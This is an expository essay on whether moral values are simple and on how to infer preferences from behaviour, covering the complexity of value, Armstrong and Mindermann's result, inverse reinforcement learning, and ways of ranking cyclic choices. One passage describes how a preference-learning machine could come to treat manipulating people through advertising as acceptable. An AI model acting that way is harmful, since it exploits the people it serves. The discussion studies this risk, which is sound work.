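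This advice seems hard to apply. Diverting the trolley in the tractor case also harms one person to save five, so the simple rule seems to cover it. The advice would not have helped Kant either, because marriage is not an exotic case. Widely shared prejudices are mostly about everyday life, and Powers would keep the everyday cases. A better warning sign for Kant was that the exception for husbands had no basis in the rest of his theory.

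### Whether values are simple

Hanson's argument needs some reason to expect the right principles to be simple, but Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are complex. According to his complexity-of-value thesis, the shortest program that captured everything people care about would be very long. Evolution gave people many separate desires because each helped their ancestors reproduce, and nothing in that process would make those desires follow from a single principle.

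The entry *Complexity of value* in the online encyclopedia Arbital contrasts values with knowledge. Hunter-gatherers never needed general relativity, but people can understand it because the same basic principles of reasoning apply to both physics and practical problems. According to the thesis, values have no such simple core. Yudkowsky's main concern is artificial intelligence. If he is right, an AI could become very good at learning facts without acquiring human values, and a programmer who gave it a simple goal would almost certainly leave out something important.

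A critic on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, accepted that human behaviour is complicated but asked why we should assume that all of it expresses what people value. Some people with Tourette's syndrome curse at random, and others easily become addicted to gambling, but few of them would want an ideal future to include these tendencies. If our real values are the ones we would endorse after long reflection, we might discard most of the complexity.

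Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether we would want to keep boredom, which stops people from being satisfied with one pleasant experience repeated forever. Defenders of the thesis thought we would, but the critic wasn't sure. When he tried to work out why a future of endless repetition seemed bad, he could find only a dislike of things that are too easy, which might come from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge.

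Defenders of the thesis made several other replies:

- Some values protect themselves. People who love their families would not choose to stop loving them, however long they reflected. The counter-argument was that beliefs can protect themselves too, which is no reason to think they are true.
- Very few of the values that a brain could have are simple, and brains contain a great deal of accidental detail. On this view, we need strong evidence before we expect reflection to produce something simple.
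- Even utilitarianism is less simple than it looks. A utilitarian has to decide what counts as a pleasure, whether two identical copies of a mind count twice, and how to compare infinite amounts of happiness. A program would need an exact answer to every such question.

Another reply was that Occam's razor applies to facts but not to values. Occam's razor is the principle that if two explanations fit the evidence equally well, the simpler one is more likely to be true. Someone who enjoys both music and football would have simpler values if she gave one of them up, but she would not be correcting a mistake.

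This is right about wants themselves, but what a person would endorse after reflection is a fact about that person, so Occam's razor does apply to theories about it. Occam's razor favours the simplest theory that fits the evidence, but even that theory may be long. A town's telephone directory, for example, contains thousands of numbers that follow no formula, and someone who used Occam's razor properly would not expect to find one.

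The critic was right that complicated behaviour doesn't prove that our values are complicated, which makes it harder to infer what people want from what they do. But this gives us no reason to expect simple values. The result of reflection may also depend on whether a person starts out admiring simplicity or distrusting it. An admirer will use simplicity to decide which desires to discard, while a sceptic will take care to keep those desires, and each could end up satisfied with values that the other would reject.

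### One basic principle or several

Some philosophers think that all moral duties follow from one principle. For utilitarians the principle is that we should maximise well-being, and for Kantians it is the categorical imperative, one version of which forbids treating people merely as means. Others follow W. D. Ross, who wrote in 1930 that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic". He defended a list of separate duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring people, that can conflict and don't follow from a more basic principle.

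In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao explains why a single principle might be more likely to be true than several. If two students hand in identical essays, they probably worked together, because writing the same words separately would be an extraordinary coincidence. Similarly, if many different kinds of act are wrong, a single reason may be more likely than a separate reason for each.

Suppose we judge ten kinds of act to be wrong, including injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness. If there may or may not be a separate duty against each one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of duties, and only one of them makes all ten acts wrong. Suppose instead that a single feature makes acts wrong, and that one of the 20 candidates for that feature fits all ten judgments. If the possibilities within each theory are equally likely, our judgments have a probability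 of 1/20 under the single-feature theory and 1/1,024 under the separate-duties theory, so they are about 51 times as probable under the first.

The comparison changes if the best single principle conflicts with one of our ten judgments and no other candidate comes close. The evidence still favours a single principle by about 2 to 1 if each judgment has a 10% chance of being wrong, but it favours separate duties by about 2 to 1 if the chance is only 1%. This fits Zhao's explanation of why philosophers disagree. Ross thought the basic duties were self-evident, so he had little reason to give any up for a neater theory. Michael Huemer, who thinks many intuitions come from bias, is much more willing to revise them.

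The argument depends heavily on the number of candidate features. With about 1,000 possible features instead of 20, a single principle would lose all its advantage, even if one of those features fitted every judgment. Philosophers can invent new features whenever the old ones fail, so the number may be large. And someone who believes in separate duties needn't think that all 1,024 combinations are equally likely, since she may have thought from the start that any sensible morality would forbid both injury and promise-breaking.

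### Simplicity without moral truths

These arguments assume that a moral theory can be true or false. A reader of *Minimal Morality* objected that an intuition can't be wrong unless there is a right answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly observes that philosophers often fit curves to intuitions as though the intuitions were evidence of true underlying principles, even when they don't believe such principles exist.

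Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths. Zhao argues that anti-realists, who deny this, may have no good reason to let simplicity override their intuitions. He considers three reasons they might give.

An anti-realist could say that simple theories are easier to use. But people make most everyday moral judgments quickly and without effort, whereas a utilitarian may have to predict all the consequences of many acts. Even if simple theories were more convenient, it is unclear how many intuitions we should give up for convenience.

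A second possible reason is that treating cases differently without a justification is unfair. Shelly Kagan gives the example of a slaveholder whose judgments about when to help someone being whipped depend on the victim's skin colour. Nothing deeper supports this distinction, so we should reject it. Kagan thinks the distinction between doing harm and allowing it has no deeper support either. Zhao replies that most people have a strong intuition that drowning someone is worse than letting them drown, and that it is unclear whether they are any more committed to a general rule against unsupported distinctions. If they are more committed to the intuition, they should keep it and limit the rule. Every theory also has to accept some distinction without deeper support, and Kagan's own theory treats the difference between producing the most good and producing less as basic.

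Finally, an anti-realist might favor simple theories just because they like them. Jonathan Bennett said he wanted general principles because he wished to be whole and interconnected as a person. Zhao objects that moral judgments also apply to other people. If everyone else in a group wants to go to the park, it would be selfish to insist on a film because you prefer it. Zhao thinks it would be just as selfish to condemn people for breaking a rule you adopted because you like simple rules.

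Zhao allows anti-realists to revise their moral views in places, for example where two judgments contradict each other or where a distinction seems arbitrary on reflection. But he thinks they can't justify overturning large numbers of judgments to make the whole system simpler.

However, his definition of realism is broad enough to include views on which moral truths depend on human minds, such as the view that what is right is whatever people would endorse after full reflection. So someone can use the curve-fitting argument without believing that morality would exist even if people didn't. But this kind of realist has less reason to expect simple principles. One participant in a discussion of the LessWrong post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* remarked that if values depend on human nature, they can inherit its complexity without violating Occam's razor, and thought that simple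 values fit more naturally with moral realism.

### The habit of simplifying

Many people find simple moral theories attractive without having an argument for simplicity. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky describes meeting people who think they have found one great moral principle from which all other values follow. For most people, every well-known simple theory conflicts with some of their intuitions. Yet people adopt these theories, and the intuitions that don't fit often weaken or disappear.

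One possible explanation, from a discussion on LessWrong, is that when most of our judgments on a subject follow a pattern and a few don't, we tend to treat the exceptions as mistakes and replace them with whatever the pattern implies. This works well in geometry. People's guesses about which of two shapes is bigger mostly agree with the mathematical concept of area, so someone whose guess disagrees with the calculated area has good reason to change her mind.

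In geometry, though, she can check which shape has the greater area by cutting both out of the same sheet of card and seeing which is heavier. She has no comparable way to find out which is mistaken when a moral theory conflicts with an intuition. If she uses the habit in ethics anyway, her conclusions may depend on which theory she meets first.

Suppose two people start with the same ten intuitions. Theory A fits cases 1 to 8 and theory B fits cases 3 to 10, so neither has an advantage. One person reads about A first, finds it convincing, and changes her mind about cases 9 and 10. When she later reads about B, it fits only six of her ten judgments, because it never fitted cases 1 and 2 and she has changed her mind about 9 and 10. The other person reads about B first, changes his mind about cases 1 and 2, and then finds that A fits only six of his judgments. Both now have consistent views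 and a simple theory that fits all of them, but they disagree on four of the ten cases.

This explanation is a conjecture. It might help explain why some people become utilitarians and others egoists, who think that people should pursue their own interests, but those people may simply have had different intuitions to begin with. Some participants in the discussion also doubted that adopting a theory changes people very much, noting that simple theories have extreme implications that few of their supporters act on. *Morality Isn’t Logical*, another LessWrong post, raises the more general worry that moral reasoning may reach different conclusions depending on the order in which someone considers the arguments.

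People sometimes keep intuitions that their theory fails to fit and explain them as means to an end. In *Minimal Morality*, for example, Hanson says that lying is usually wrong because it harms the people who believe the lie more than it benefits the liar. He may be right, but almost any rule that people value has some good effects, so a theory about satisfying wants can explain most rules this way. Its success in doing so is therefore weaker evidence that the theory is true.

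A philosopher could reduce the influence of order by writing down her intuitions before she reads any theories, and comparing each theory with the original list. If A and B both fitted eight of the ten intuitions, she would notice the tie. She couldn't tell from the list which theory was right where they disagreed, and if everyone around her shared a prejudice, the list would probably include it.

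## Inferring what someone wants by looking for the simplest explanation

Philosophers can ask people for their moral judgments, but an observer who wants to know someone's goals often has only that person's behaviour to go on. Behaviour depends on what the person wants and on how well they pursue it. If a chess player loses a game, she may have wanted to win and played badly, or she may have lost on purpose.

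Economists who study revealed preference assume that shoppers buy what they mean to buy. AI researchers usually make a similar assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions so that a machine can pursue those goals. But people make systematic mistakes, and a machine that treats those mistakes as goals will help people make more of them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that looking for the simplest combination of goals and mistakes that explains a person's actions won't solve this problem.

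### Policies, planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann use three terms to describe a person:

- Her policy, π, is what she does in each possible situation.
- Her reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1, higher for what she wants more.
- Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It includes her skill, her biases and her false beliefs.

A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if

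p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's job as easy as possible by assuming that he already knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing. He only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives. So if we assume nothing about the planner, behaviour cannot rule out any goal. They call this a "no free lunch" result, after a family of theorems showing that no method of learning succeeds without assumptions.

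The theorem matters to anyone who has to act on the person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that whatever a machine does for her, there is some reward function under which it earns less than the best plan would have, with a shortfall at least half as large as the largest possible one. If the largest possible shortfall is 100 units of reward, every plan open to the machine risks a shortfall of at least 50.

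### Two explanations of a lost game

Suppose a draw is impossible and the chess player has three legal moves, which give her a 60%, 30% and 5% chance of winning. She chooses the third move and loses. If a win is worth 1 to her and a loss −1, the three moves have expected rewards of 0.2, −0.4 and −0.9, and she has chosen the worst. If a loss is worth 1 and a win −1, the expected rewards are −0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and she has chosen the best.

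We would normally settle the matter by looking at the rest of her behaviour. Perhaps she usually plays the strongest move, studies openings in the evenings and sighs when she loses. But we can explain all of this by saying that she wants to lose and is hopeless at it. For any planner p, there is a planner −p that reverses whatever reward function it receives and then does what p would do. Reversing the reward function as well cancels this out:

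(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The two travellers with opposite preferences chose different holidays, but here the reward functions are exact opposites and the behaviour is still the same in every situation.

### Why the absurd explanations are also simple

Nobody would believe that the chess player is trying to lose, and the usual reason for rejecting such a theory is that it is needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complication by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They then consider three explanations that fit any policy whatever:

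| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing (every action is worth 0) | She ignores her goals and follows π |
| To do what π prescribes (worth 1, anything else 0) | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Not to do what π prescribes (worth −1, anything else 0) | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

None of these explanations would help a machine serve her, but all of them are short. A programmer can start with the shortest program that gives an explanation fitting her behaviour, add an instruction to apply its planner to its reward function, which produces π, and then add a few lines that turn π into one of the explanations in the table. If the simplest explanation takes a million bits and the extra lines take 100, each explanation in the table takes at most 1,000,100 bits. The reversed explanation, in which she wants to lose, also needs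 only a few extra lines to put in the two minus signs.

The proof assumes a programming language in which these extra steps are short. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation was the single symbol 0 and all the others were very long, but they would have to know the correct explanation first.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the first explanation runs π only once and so takes hardly any longer than the behaviour itself. The second explanation may be slower, since a chess player with 30 legal moves would have to check each of them against π.

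### Kokotajlo's reply

Armstrong and Mindermann have proved that the absurd explanations are almost as short as the shortest one. To conclude that Occam's razor would pick the wrong explanation, they also need the sensible one to be longer than the absurd ones. They conjecture that it is and give three arguments in support.

First, a sensible explanation contains a lot of detail about people's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their planners would have to include the size of these effects for each person. Second, identifying biases requires judgments that the behaviour doesn't settle. People disagree about which answers to Allais's lottery problem are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers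 and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate goals from mistakes and haven't found one.

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied in an online discussion that none of this shows that the sensible explanation is longer than its rivals. Her behaviour is complicated, and the shortest way to describe it may be to write down her real goals and how she really pursues them. In that case, every explanation in the table contains π, so it also contains the sensible explanation and is slightly longer. Kokotajlo accepted that the sensible explanation contains more information than the policy, but said that this is true of any way of generating the policy.

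He also thought that the argument would prove too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. They could instead say that the universe began as an empty void and that its only law is a complete list of everything that happens. This "explanation" is also only a little longer than the shortest one, yet most people don't conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics. (Some do have doubts. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, or for using them to guide decisions.)

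Armstrong answered that physicists mainly want to predict events, which corresponds to finding the policy, and that splitting the policy in two is a further task. Kokotajlo pointed out that physicists also need the split, to work out what would have happened if things had started differently. Another participant replied that physicists can test such claims by experiment. I think this difference is important, because a physicist can set up the same apparatus in a new starting position, but nobody can give the chess player a new reward function while leaving her planner alone. Offering her money to lose would only show us her policy when she is offered money.

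Armstrong's main argument was that the sensible explanation includes information we don't need to predict what she will do, namely which of her actions are mistakes. He compared it to a compressed file that unpacks into two unrelated pictures, which has to be bigger than a file containing only one of them. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the pictures are unrelated. If her behaviour really comes from goals and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest description of the behaviour might already identify the mistakes. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but thought that someone would have found a simple way of doing it by now if there were one. Another commenter doubted that anything like a reward function drives people's behaviour, which would make it a remarkable coincidence if the shortest description contained one.

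The dispute is about whether the sensible explanation is the shortest, and neither side has proved its case. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so one that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is right, this penalty might be enough to rule out the explanations in the table decisively. But translating the explanations into another programming language can change their lengths by much more than 20 bits, so which one is shortest may depend on the language.

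The reversed explanation is even harder to reject. In the chess example, "choose the highest" is no shorter than "choose the lowest", and "1 for a win" is no shorter than "1 for a loss". Kokotajlo thought that if this were a problem, we could equally well add two cancelling minus signs to any scientific theory. Those signs would do no harm as long as scientists used the whole theory, but a machine that takes the reward function without the planner keeps only one of them, so they no longer cancel.

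Kokotajlo also suspected, for other reasons, that Occam's razor is insufficient, but he gave an example in which it seems to work. A man says he wants to help the poor, but he gives little, gives publicly and doesn't check whether his gifts do any good. We can explain this by a sincere wish to help and a separate excuse for each failing, or by a wish to look generous. Most of us would prefer the second explanation because it is simpler, but we can do so only because we have already assumed that he is reasonably good at getting what he wants.

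### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs of this kind, about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions.

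One common assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, as in the softmax rule that Helzner used. It implies that a chess player who usually plays strong moves wants to win. But it gives the wrong answer when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. If a man with a toothache puts off going to the dentist every week for a year, the assumption implies that he prefers having the toothache to going.

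An observer can also assume a person's goal and infer their beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers care only about winning the game. They then used the directions of the players' serves to estimate how likely the players thought each serve was to succeed. The method would fail if a player had a different goal, such as losing in return for a bribe.

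Sometimes we could learn more about what a person wants by looking at how she reaches her decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that he probably doesn't have those cards, or she may be in love with him, think from his confidence that he does have them, and want him to win. If we could see whether she was calculating the odds or studying his manner, we would know which explanation was right. But we would first have to know which processes in her brain were doing the calculating, and we can't infer that from her behaviour either.

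These assumptions matter most when a machine can influence the person it is watching. The online post *humans have no values* imagines an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keeps pressing another. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch interferes with it. It may instead want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it to do so, or it may want to press whichever button the switch selects. Advertisements raise the same question. A machine that assumes people want whatever they buy after seeing an advertisement will treat it as acceptable to manipulate them into buying things that are easy to supply.

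### What stronger assumptions reveal

Even if we assume that someone is perfectly rational, we can't always tell what she wants. Suppose a student enrols on a two-year course and finishes it. Here are two possible reward functions:

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling | −10 | 40 |
| Finishing the second year | 100 | 50 |
| Dropping out after the first year | 0 | −50 |

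Under both explanations, enrolling and finishing is worth 90 in total, dropping out is worth −10, and never enrolling is worth 0, so we can't work out which is right from any choice she makes about the course. But suppose the college announces that it will close after the first year and still lets people enrol. Under the first explanation she would stay away, because she would lose 10 by enrolling and gain nothing, whereas under the second she would enrol.

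Economists and computer scientists have a general formula for this ambiguity. If s is the present situation, a the action and s′ the next situation, we can replace a reward function r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of h(s′)) − h(s)

where β measures how much the person cares about the future and h can be any function of the situation. In the student's case β is 1, and h is 50 at the start of the second year and 0 otherwise. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data from a single environment can remove this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust report a proof that watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can remove it, leaving only an arbitrary constant. The college's closure would be such a change. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is worse, because they allow the observer to see every environment and he still can't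 find the reward function.

An observer who relaxes the assumption of perfect rationality can learn less. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies the comparisons that AI companies collect by asking people which of two answers is better. In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds that someone picks the first answer is

η + βΔ

where Δ is how much better the first answer really is, β is now how much attention the person pays, and η is any tendency to pick it regardless, perhaps because it is longer. Suppose η is 0 and 55% of people pick the first answer. The answers may be nearly equal, with Δ at 0.2 and β at 1. Or the first may be far better in a way that few people notice, with Δ at 4 and β at 0.05. More votes won't distinguish the two cases, and if η can be anything, the votes are compatible with any values at all.

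Response times can help us infer what someone wants. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A person's choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. But to use this information, we have to assume that people take longer over closer choices, which is another assumption about the planner.

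Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* how much can depend on such assumptions. They consider someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, we can learn which option she likes best, but not necessarily how much she likes the others. If we assume instead that she follows the softmax rule and that her estimates of her own tastes become accurate, we can learn a score for how much she likes each option, once we fix what the scores add up to.

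Knowing what an agent wants isn't always enough to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that wants the best results for its patients and knows exactly how well two treatments work. It then has to treat people who are also taking a drug that changes their blood pressure. The AI might believe that the first treatment succeeds in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%, or it might believe that the figures are 80% and 40%. Both beliefs fit everything it has done and seen so far, but they lead to opposite choices.

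### Inferring values from other values

People also care about many things that their behaviour never shows. Hardly anyone has had the chance to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom, for example. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that a machine could infer this from their other values. People want to stay healthy and scorpions threaten their health, so people don't want scorpions nearby.

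On this account, the value of an outcome is whatever it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose Miriam gives having flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. She believes that a vaccination would reduce her chance of catching flu from 10% to 4%. If being vaccinated is worth nothing to her in itself, its value is

(0.04 × −100) − (0.10 × −100) = 6

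so we can predict that she will want the vaccination. We can also reason in the other direction. If we see her getting vaccinated, we can infer that she doesn't want flu. An ordinary utility function doesn't record that she values one thing for the sake of another, so a machine that learned only her utilities might conclude that she enjoys injections.

As de Font-Reaulx points out, this makes people's values much more predictable than a long list of their wishes would suggest. We can be confident that people would not want an entirely new kind of catastrophe, because it would destroy things they already care about. The list of things people value for their own sake may still be long, so Yudkowsky could still be right that human values are complex. But a machine could learn that list and work out much of the rest from it.

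The method doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and de Font-Reaulx doesn't claim it does. It assumes that Miriam pursues her goals sensibly. We also need to know what she believes, because she would also get vaccinated if she wanted flu and thought the vaccine would cause it. Like the axioms of expected utility, the formula fits a set of values and its opposite equally well.

Suppose a man values smoking only because he believes it is harmless. A machine could infer from this, and from how much he cares about his health, that he wouldn't want to smoke if he knew the truth. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the machine should then help him smoke.

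## Turning inconsistent preferences into a consistent ranking

An observer trying to infer what someone wants may find that no single ranking fits all of that person's choices. If the observer must act on the person's behalf anyway, the observer will have to give some of those choices priority over others.

Suppose a canteen serves two of three dishes, A, B and C, each day. One customer eats there for 30 days, and each pair of dishes is offered 10 times. She chooses A over B 8 times, B over C 7 times and C over A 6 times, so her usual choices form a cycle. The cook plans to serve only one dish from now on, with another in reserve, and wants to know which would suit the customer best.

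### Counting disagreements

The cook can take each possible ranking of the dishes and count the lunches at which she chose the lower-ranked one. Three of the six rankings reverse just one link of the cycle:

| Ranking | Disagreements over A and B | Over B and C | Over A and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 3 | 4 | 15 |

The other three rankings have 15, 17 and 19 disagreements. The ranking A, B, C has the fewest because it reverses the weakest link, C's 6–4 lead over A. Voting theorists use the same rule to combine ballots, and electowiki's *Kemeny–Young method* gives a statistical reason for it. Suppose the customer has a true ranking and follows it at each lunch with probability p, which is more than a half. If her slips are independent, a ranking with d disagreements gives her 30 choices a probability of

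p³⁰⁻ᵈ(1 − p)ᵈ

The probability of her choices is highest when d is lowest. If p is 0.7, her choices are about 5.4 times as probable under the ranking A, B, C as under C, A, B. If p is 0.6, they are only 2.25 times as probable.

The formula assumes she is as likely to choose wrongly between her favourite and least favourite dishes as between two dishes next to each other in her ranking. But people usually make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. If her true ranking were A, B, C, the choice between A and C should have been her easiest, yet it accounts for more than half of the choices that contradict that ranking.

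Eleven disagreements also don't show that she has a ranking at all, because someone who tossed a coin at every lunch would average between 11 and 12 disagreements with their best-fitting ranking. Three hundred lunches with choices in the same proportions would rule out coin-tossing, but the cycle would remain and the cook would still have to decide how to break it.

### Other ways to break the cycle

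The online writer niplav compares several ways to make inconsistent preferences consistent in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* (2024). One method draws an arrow from each preferred option to the option it beats, then looks for the consistent ranking that requires adding or removing the fewest arrows. Suppose someone usually chooses dish A over B, B over C, and C over A. The arrows show which dish usually wins but not by how much, and reversing any one of them removes the cycle. The rankings A-B-C, C-A-B and B-C-A are therefore equally close to the original preferences, so dish A could come first, second or last.

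Another repair, the Hodge decomposition, uses the size of each lead. The customer chose A over B by a margin of 6, B over C by 4 and C over A by 2. The method splits each margin into a part that scores for the dishes can explain and a part that runs equally round the cycle:

- A over B: 6 = 2 + 4
- B over C: 4 = 0 + 4
- C over A: 2 = −2 + 4

Discarding the cycle leaves A ahead of both B and C by 2, with B and C tied. So the cook should still serve A, but it no longer matters whether B or C is the reserve.

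A participant in an online discussion imagined someone with cyclic preferences among ice-cream flavours consulting two coaches. One coach, who uses the Hodge decomposition, tells her to regard all the flavours as equally good. The other tells her to reverse one preference and keep the rest. She should choose the first coach if she dislikes breaking the cycle at an arbitrary point, and the second if she would rather give up as few preferences as possible, but her preferences among the flavours don't determine which of these matters more.

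The Hodge decomposition is also much faster. Ten dishes have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and no known method quickly finds the one with the fewest disagreements in every case. In an earlier summary, niplav (2023) judges two repair methods on seven criteria and reports that two of the criteria are incompatible, so no method could meet all seven. niplav found no satisfactory repair for preferences among lotteries, where people make choices like those in Allais's paradox.

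In a 2022 LessWrong post, Jan Kirchner trained a neural network to give each option a utility. He assumed that people choose by the softmax rule, which makes them more likely to pick the better of two options when the difference in utility is larger. Kirchner tested the network on a short list of made-up options, and it recovered the right order even when 10% of the choices were random. When he built a loop into the choices, the network gave the options in the loop nearly equal utilities.

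Fitting this rule to the 30 lunches gives B and C the same utility and A slightly more. It predicts that the customer will choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 50% of the time and C over A 40% of the time. The actual rates were 80%, 70% and 60%, each 20 points higher than predicted, so the best-fitting utility function misses the cycle, which is the one regular feature of her choices. A reader of Kirchner's post was uneasy about approximating very inconsistent preferences this way, and suggested that an AI should perhaps point out the conflict and ask the person to resolve it.

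### What economists assume about the inconsistency

Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose, so they need a way to handle choices that conflict. Measures based on GARP, the test of whether a shopper's purchases fit a utility function, show how serious the conflict is but not which option is better for the shopper.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose a measure that does both. For each choice, they count the available options that a ranking places above the chosen one. They select the ranking with the lowest average count, and that average is the "swaps index". When every menu has two options, this is the same as counting disagreements, so the customer's ranking is A, B, C and her index is 11/30. On larger menus, the index also measures how bad a mistake is. If the canteen served all three dishes and her true ranking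 was A, B, C, choosing B would count as one swap and C as two.

They assume that she has a true ranking but sometimes fails to follow it, because she is inattentive, miscalculates or picks up the wrong thing. They prove that the index finds her true ranking if, for every pair of options, she chooses the better one more often than the worse one. No ranking of the dishes meets this condition in the customer's record, so the index may not find her true ranking. The index can also go wrong when people overlook good options. If the best dish is at the far end of the counter and she seldom notices it, the index will rank it too low.

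Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Choice and individual welfare*, look for a reasonable rule that turns any record of choices into a complete ranking. They call such a rule an individual welfare functional. They make no assumption about where the inconsistency comes from, and they argue that choices alone can't show whether someone is making mistakes or has no consistent preference.

Their main requirement is that if a person's weekday choices support x over y, and so do her weekend choices, the two sets together must support x over y. With some further conditions, this leads to a scoring rule. An option's score is the sum, over all the menus that include it, of how often she chose it from that menu multiplied by a weight for the menu. If every pair of dishes has a weight of 1, the scores are

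- A: 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2
- B: 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9
- C: 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9

B and C tie, as they did under the Hodge decomposition. B beat C when the customer chose between them, but C did better against A.

Whoever applies the rule has to choose the weights. In Chambers and Hayashi's example, you are buying a present for a friend who chooses x when offered x or y, but y when offered x, y or z. You should buy x if choices from two options have more weight, and y if choices from three do. The weights matter only when choices conflict, because the rule always returns a person's own ranking if her choices are consistent.

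Chambers and Hayashi acknowledge that relying on people's choices in this way can mislead. If people who try an addictive drug never stop taking it, their rule implies that the drug makes them better off. Someone who chose x five times and then y five times has probably learned that she prefers y, but the rule ignores the order of her choices.

Dziewulski (2021), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, assumes that people choose something close to the best. A person may choose x from a menu only if, for every other option y on it,

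u(x) + δ(y) ≥ u(y)

where δ(y) is a margin too small for her to notice or care about. She may be unable to tell similar options apart, her preferences may be imprecise, or she may not think it worth the effort to switch to something slightly better.

Suppose a traveller prefers shorter journeys but doesn't notice a difference of less than five minutes. She might choose a 34-minute journey over a 30-minute one, and a 38-minute journey over a 34-minute one, but she would choose 30 minutes over 38. Her choices form a cycle even though her true ranking is obviously from shortest to longest. The model permits this because unnoticed differences can add up to one she notices, but it doesn't allow her clear preferences to form a cycle.

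An observer can recover part of the customer's ranking if he knows that some options are objectively better than others. Suppose she picks x from a menu that includes something so much better than y that she would never have picked y. Then x must be better than y, because x was close enough to the best option and y was not. Without such outside knowledge, the model fits any choices and doesn't rule out any ranking of the three dishes, because she might find them almost equally good or her margins might be large.

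Apesteguia and Ballester also describe a more cautious rule, by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It allows for circumstances that affect what people choose but not how well off the choice leaves them, such as the order of dishes on a menu. It ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. These are the four verdicts on the lunches:

| Proposal | Assumed source of the inconsistency | Verdict |
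|---|---|---|
| Swaps index | Mistakes in following a true ranking | A, then B, then C |
| Welfare functional with equal weights | None assumed | A, then B and C equal |
| Approximate utility maximisation | Differences too small to notice or matter | Any ranking is possible |
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | Circumstances that don't affect welfare | No dish ranks above another |

A cautious rule can still lead an observer to odd conclusions. In one of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples, a person makes 100 choices. She picks x over y 48 times, y over z 48 times, z over x twice, and y twice when all three are available. The swaps index ranks them x, y, z. Bernheim and Rangel's rule places z above x because she never picked x when z was available, though that covers only four choices.

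The cook could do better by asking the customer why her choices vary. If she often misreads the menu, counting disagreements makes sense. If she judges dishes by price, taste and healthiness, and chooses whichever is better on two of the three, she may have made no mistakes, and a ranking would then contradict choices she meant to make.

### Whether there was an inconsistency

Her choices may not conflict. Perhaps C is a hot stew, and she chose it over A only on cold days. Sen had this kind of fact in mind when he called purely internal consistency "essentially confused" in his 1993 lecture on choice. A purely internal test compares a person's choices only with one another, without considering what she was trying to do.

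In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) describe two of Amartya Sen's examples. In the first, a dinner guest leaves the last apple but would take one if there were two. If x is taking nothing and y and z are taking one apple or the other, the guest chooses x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}. In the second, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. If x is tea, y is staying at home and z is cocaine, she too chooses x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}.

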